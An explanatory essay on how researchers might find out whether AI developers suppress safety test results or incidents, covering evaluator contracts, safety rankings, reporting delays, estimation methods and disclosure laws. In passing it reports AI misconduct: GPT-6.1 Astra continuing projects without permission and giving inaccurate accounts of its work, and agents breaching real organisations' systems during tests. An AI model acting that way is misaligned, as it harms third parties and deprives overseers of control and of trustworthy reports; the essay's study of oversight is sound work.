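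Public information about GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is uneven. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced in early September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its cybersecurity tests, meaning that with the right tools it could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Neither Mint nor Rai reports any cybersecurity result for GPT-6.1 Astra.

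What they report about the newer model concerns its conduct, and without numbers:

- it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission;
- it sometimes failed to give an accurate account of what it had done;
- it was less inclined to become "lazy" when a task got difficult.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the *Journal* didn't identify them. Jain described faults in scope and honesty, so the evaluations may have tested those, but this is a guess. All three articles rely on the same *Journal* report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

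The missing cybersecurity result is poor evidence that OpenAI suppressed one. The company had shelved the model before release, and the White House pledge covers public releases. Jain also had no particular reason to discuss the other tests when explaining a decision that, according to OpenAI, concerned scope and honesty. Showing suppression would require evidence that OpenAI had promised the result or had published comparable results for other unreleased models.

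The case shows that a company will sometimes volunteer bad news about its own model, but this kind of bad news is the easiest to volunteer. Explaining why it won't sell a model lets a company show that it has standards, whereas publishing the same results about a model already on sale would alarm its customers. Jain's openness therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would be as forthcoming about a failed test of a product in use.

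In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before launch. A researcher who builds her list of evaluations from system cards will also miss any tests of a model that the company used for months but never released.

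### Contracts and fear of dismissal

Fear can also lead the people who ran the tests to censor themselves. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI usually asks its outside red-teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements covering certain details of the vulnerabilities they find. There is often a good reason for this, since attackers could use a published vulnerability until somebody fixes it. But the agreement could also make a cautious tester avoid mentioning things it doesn't cover, such as having had too little time. OpenAI publishes the names of people and groups who take part, so a researcher can ask each of them what they are free to discuss. The researcher could also compare what they say they signed with OpenAI's published explanation of its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers.

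A non-disparagement agreement is broader because it forbids criticism even when no secret is involved. An engineer who has signed one may be unable to say that her former employer rushes its tests, even if newspapers have already reported it. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but that Meta undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

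Dismissals can have a similar effect without any new contract. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

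Balesni had just lost his job and was passing on what others had told him, so his account of the mood needs checking with people who still work there. If the remaining staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that two colleagues were fired for talking to an evaluator, they will probably talk less, including about things that company policy allows. A researcher could check for this by asking evaluators whether employees became slower to answer, or began to insist on having a lawyer present, after that week in October.

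People who test models without an invitation face a different threat. The company could close their accounts or sue them, because probing a model's safeguards can break the terms of use. Some researchers have therefore called for a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to punish people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. If several developers adopted one on known dates, researchers could compare the vulnerabilities that testers published before and after, as others compared employee reviews before and after states limited non-disclosure agreements. A safe harbour wouldn't help employees, because they could still lose their jobs.

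### What the embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could in principle see tests that never reach a system card. By late November both companies had signed up evaluators, on terms that let them publish some but not all of what they learn.

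Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic adds that it can't make everything public, because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine such material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

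Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for that work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that wanted to keep a large contract could soften a report without being asked, and no clause about publication would reveal that.

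OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for further access, sees the report before publication, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

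The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers cannot infer from its silence whether those models behave well or badly. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research has somewhat different terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the team's disclosure rules. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo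 can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped a test when the early results looked bad. If no log or document supports her, and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report what she said. But it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce may also say which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These rights are valuable because readers who would otherwise have known nothing about a result can learn that OpenAI withheld something, and ask why.

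However, an evaluator can disclose only the gaps it knows about, and what it may examine is decided before its work begins. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some of the evaluators speak to and gives each organisation different access. It also notes OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment of the company will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it has permission to study.

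NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable. OpenAI responds that each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs. It presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Given the terms, Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

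Time also limits what evaluators find. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had a total of six days on site to investigate the attack OpenAI's agents made on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A test may be missing from such a report because the evaluators didn't have time to run it.

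### What the AI Safety Index measures

Someone without access to a company might consult a published ranking such as the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, which assesses nine developers using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mainly from public documents but also from a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

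Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For "information sharing", grades ranged from a B+ for Anthropic to a D- for DeepSeek and Mistral.

That D- is a grade for information sharing, which has ten indicators. None of them covers whether a company published the results of its dangerous-capability tests, so the grade doesn't measure whether it is hiding them. Five concern whether the company cooperated with voluntary schemes or signed statements. A company that published the results of every test it ran could still lose marks for not answering the institute's own survey or not endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being.

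The grades for "risk assessment" are more relevant, because they cover tests for dangerous capabilities and how openly a company describes its methods. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all received an F. But an F could mean that a company ran no serious tests or that it ran many and told nobody, so the grade doesn't show whether the company has any results to withhold. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

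Changes over time are a little more informative, since 35 of the 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and for the first time since the index began, it didn't answer the survey. It might have had more to hide, but it's equally possible that its safety work had deteriorated or that nobody there had time for the survey. The grade would look much the same in each case.

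A good grade doesn't rule out suppression either. If a developer publishes 40 test results in full and withholds the one that went badly, graders who have only the public documents will think the company is unusually open. The index's grading sheets may be more useful than the grades for finding that test, because they set out the evidence for each company indicator by indicator. A researcher can use them to start a list of what the company should have published.

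## Estimating how many AI incidents go unreported

A company can keep a safety evaluation to itself, but an incident often affects outsiders, who may notice it and say so. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to the broadcaster KQED.

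If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, the public might never have heard of it, either because OpenAI missed it too or because OpenAI noticed and kept quiet. Researchers need separate estimates of how many incidents go unnoticed and how many are noticed but not disclosed, since only the second kind can involve self-censorship. A law requiring everyone to disclose the incidents they knew about would not reveal the ones nobody had noticed.

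### Five cases from 2026

The table covers five cases in which AI models or agents did something unauthorised on other people's systems. A dash marks an unknown date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | End of July | – | 18 September | *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
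| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | May | Weeks before the press report | – | September | Reuters, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent breaches an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Hugging Face noticed first | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The dates for Anthropic come from the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth breach, and Meta has disclosed one of its own.

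### Who waited, and for how long

The Medicare case has the best records, because an Australian senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. In Australian time, the agent got into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The government announced it on 24 September. The delay therefore has three parts:

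OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 days to tell the agency. The government told the public 14 days after that, for a total delay of 97 days.

The breach seems to have gone unreported for the first 54 days because of poor detection. OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had good reason to complain, but it hadn't noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would also look at why government systems had missed it.

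OpenAI knew for the next 29 days and didn't tell the agency. The records show that it knew by 12 August, but it may have known earlier. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is believable, given how many runs OpenAI had to search, but a company can warn someone about a security hole before it finishes investigating. The portal stayed online with the hole in it until 15 September.

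OpenAI isn't solely to blame for the last 14 days. It had written to an inbox that the agency checked once a day. Staff took five days to confirm the vulnerability and nine to inform the prime minister's office. Some of them worried that OpenAI would publish first, and the agency's head of information security said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI wouldn't publish without mutual consent. When a developer has been silent about an incident, researchers should therefore ask whether the victim wanted that silence.

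On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports, none of which seemed to concern Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came from faster tracks. That would explain why the Medicare incident was missing. The agency had taken its portal offline only the evening before OpenAI published the reports, so this omission is much weaker evidence of suppression than OpenAI's silence in August.

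### Why Google kept quiet

The Gemini breaches happened in May while Irregular, an Israeli firm, was testing the model's cybersecurity skills. Irregular had built a closed environment with fake companies but mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, after discovering what had happened at Hugging Face. Google apparently didn't know until then, so the first two months or so of the delay were a failure of detection.

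Google then said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the breaches. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. A spokesperson also said Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google's reason for not telling the public was that the model had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that the company thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

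Some of Anthropic's breaches also occurred in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, so ignorance can't explain why Google was still silent in August. However, Google's news was milder. It says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, whereas Anthropic's Claude carried on, according to ETV Bharat.

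Google also had some reason to fear disclosure. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. Arnold and Llerena write that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. But no email or witness shows that fear of scrutiny influenced Google, and a company that thought the breaches were trivial would have behaved the same way.

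If Reuters is right, the German wiki case also involved a choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI's response that it was "past time" to define standards for when to share such incidents. Without a standard, employees can pass an incident around for weeks while each assumes that someone else will decide whether to publish it. That would be a failure to disclose, but not necessarily one caused by fear.

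Even the quick disclosure at Hugging Face is hard to interpret. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Outside investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew, so their report can't show whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by responding to earlier signs.

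Hugging Face's discovery also led to at least two of the others. OpenAI searched its old runs because of it, and Irregular found the Gemini breaches after learning of it. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert in July, most of the incidents in this table might be missing from it.

### Correcting for late reports

Long delays make recent months look safer than they were. In an invented example, a researcher at the end of December knows of 18 incidents that happened in March, 14 that happened in June and 8 that happened in September. Incidents seem to be getting rarer. But older records show that about 40% of incidents become public within three months, 70% within six and 90% within nine. She can correct for this by dividing each count by the share that should have become public by now:

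- March: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20
- June: 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20
- September: 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20

The apparent improvement came entirely from reporting lag, the time between an incident and its public disclosure. The September figure is also the least certain. If each incident has an independent 40% chance of becoming public within three months, eight known incidents are consistent with a total of about 11 to 35.

The correction doesn't account for incidents that never become public. The researcher calculated her 40% from old incidents that had eventually come out, so her answer of 20 estimates only how many eventually will. If companies keep another ten secret permanently, the true number for September is 30, and she couldn't tell from her data. Google's breaches might have stayed secret too if the *Journal* hadn't found out about them.

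She also has to assume that companies disclose incidents at the same speed as before. OpenAI now says it will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Promises like this might raise the share of incidents that become public within three months from 40% to 80%, for example. Eight known incidents would then imply a total of ten, but she would estimate 20 if she used the old share.

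The five real cases from 2026 are far too few to give a reliable share of incidents that become public within three months. Only the Hugging Face breach clearly did. If one in five were the rule, eight known recent incidents would imply 40 in total. All five cases also came out within ten weeks of one another because people had started to look. A search like that turns up a batch of old incidents at once, so their long delays are weak evidence of how quickly companies will disclose the next one.

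### Estimating from two overlapping lists

A researcher with two incomplete lists can sometimes estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents and another lists 40, with 12 on both (all invented). The first database contains 12 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 30% of all incidents too:

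total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200.

Together the databases contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could range from roughly 120 to 270.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Public databases of AI incidents break this assumption badly because they rely heavily on news reports. The articles about Gemini in *The Irish Times*, *Hindustan Times* and ETV Bharat all rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, so two databases that drew on different newspapers would still both have added the breaches that week, and neither could have added them earlier. If shared sources raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100, although the true number was still 200.

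Databases can also overlap too much without sharing any sources, because some incidents attract more attention. If 100 sensational incidents each have a 50% chance of appearing in each database, and 900 dull ones each have a 2% chance, each database will contain about 50 + 18 = 68 incidents, and about 25 will be in both. The formula then gives a total of about 180 incidents when there were 1,000.

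A worse problem is that capture–recapture estimates only how many incidents could have been listed but weren't, so it leaves out those that had no chance of reaching either database. If an agent does something alarming inside a company's own network and the few employees who notice say nothing, the estimate won't include that incident, however carefully the researcher does the calculation.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one database covers security breaches and the other covers harm to chatbot users, they will rarely overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The estimate also rises if the researcher fails to recognise the same incident in both lists. If she misses four of the 12 matches, it goes from 200 to 300.

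Matching AI incidents is difficult. Press accounts of the Gemini breaches don't name the three companies. Since Irregular was also involved in some of Anthropic's breaches, both developers' models could have breached the same real company, and an outsider couldn't tell. Database compilers may also disagree about what counts as one incident. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agent reached four Australian government systems in June. One compiler might enter this as one incident and another as four.

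A better pair of lists would come from people who learn about incidents in different ways, such as developers who search their own logs and victims who find an intruder. In California, both developers and members of the public can report incidents through the state's official page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could match the two sets of reports and publish the size of the overlap without naming anyone. The estimate would depend much less on newspaper coverage, but it would probably still be too low, because a developer is more likely to report an incident when it knows that the victim has noticed.

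### A comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem, since they rely partly on doctors to report suspected side effects and many doctors don't. Researchers can measure the shortfall by checking medical records. For example, if they found 200 serious reactions in one region's hospital records and the regulator had reports of ten of them, the reporting rate would be 5%. This method counts unreported reactions directly, provided the hospitals recorded them. Many of the missing reports may have nothing to do with fear, since a doctor may have been busy or unsure whether the drug was responsible.

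The closest equivalent for AI is to search a developer's logs. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident was such a search, though OpenAI conducted it itself. If OpenAI published how many of the incidents in the review its staff or software had already flagged, outsiders could estimate how well its ordinary monitoring worked. If it also published how many it had disclosed before the review, they could distinguish poor detection from a decision not to disclose.

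An outside auditor who checked runs at random could easily miss serious incidents, because they are probably rare. If she checked 10,000 runs and found none, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or 300,000 incidents in a billion runs. She would do better to start with the runs most likely to contain an incident, such as those where an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed, and then check a smaller random sample of the rest.

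Drug researchers also know roughly how many people take a medicine, so they can turn a count of side effects into a rate. Outsiders usually don't know how many runs a developer conducts. If one developer reports ten incidents and another reports two, the first may be more dangerous, more honest or bigger.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer that fails to report one faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of reportable incident:

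- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls.

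The deception category also requires that the model deceived outside a test designed to bring out deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena consider it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met the law's conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have tried every available way to complete the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company arguably fell outside it. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Similar breaches by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it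 once fought*.

The public can't see what developers have reported so far because the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, beginning on 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

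An absence of incidents in the first annual report would be poor evidence that developers hid any. Under the state's interpretation of the law, the breaches at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests would be missing even if every company had complied fully. An empty report would therefore be about as likely whether or not developers hid incidents, which means the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. It would be more informative under a law with a lower reporting threshold, because researchers would then expect some incidents to appear even in a good year.

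New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and must contain the same items as in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But developers will only have to report the same narrow set of incidents as in California, because New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, as does a law in Illinois.

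The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. OpenAI has signed a code of practice under the Act that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly count as either.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it under California's rule and until 15 August under New York's, counting from 12 August. Both deadlines fall before the email of 10 September. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because both deadlines start only once the developer has discovered the incident.

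A duty to report known incidents gives a developer some reason not to look too hard for them. A company that reviews billions of old runs will find incidents it then has to report, which it can avoid by not reviewing them. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment reveals, and the law sets no standard for how thorough the assessment must be, the company can reduce its obligations by doing a worse one. A badly designed law could therefore increase the share of known incidents that companies disclose while reducing the share of all incidents that they notice.

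OpenAI has proposed an amendment that would deal with part of this. It wants California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That should cover breaches like the ones at Hugging Face and Medicare, but it might not cover the German wiki if the agents there didn't compromise anything confidential. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

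### Testing whether the laws work

Researchers can compare disclosure before and after the start date of New York's law. The share of independently discovered incidents that developers disclosed is a better measure than the number of reports, since more capable models may cause more incidents regardless of the law. In a hypothetical example, victims find ten incidents in the year before a law takes effect, and developers disclose four of them. In the year after, victims find 20 and developers disclose 16. Disclosures have quadrupled, but the disclosure rate has only doubled, from 40% to 80%, because the number of incidents also doubled.

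Finding a comparison group for a difference-in-differences study is harder, because the same few companies fall under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Researchers could instead compare incidents that a law covers with similar ones just outside its definition. If disclosure became faster only for the covered incidents, the law would be a likely cause. There may be hardly any covered incidents to compare, though, because most categories in the present definitions require somebody to have been hurt.

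OpenAI published its reporting framework three and a half months before the RAISE Act takes effect, so faster disclosure in early 2027 might be due to the framework rather than the Act. A researcher could check whether developers without such a framework also began disclosing faster.

She would also need to know when each developer discovered each incident. California's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline runs from it. If California and New York added that date to their forms, officials could see how much of each delay came before the developer discovered the incident and how much came after.
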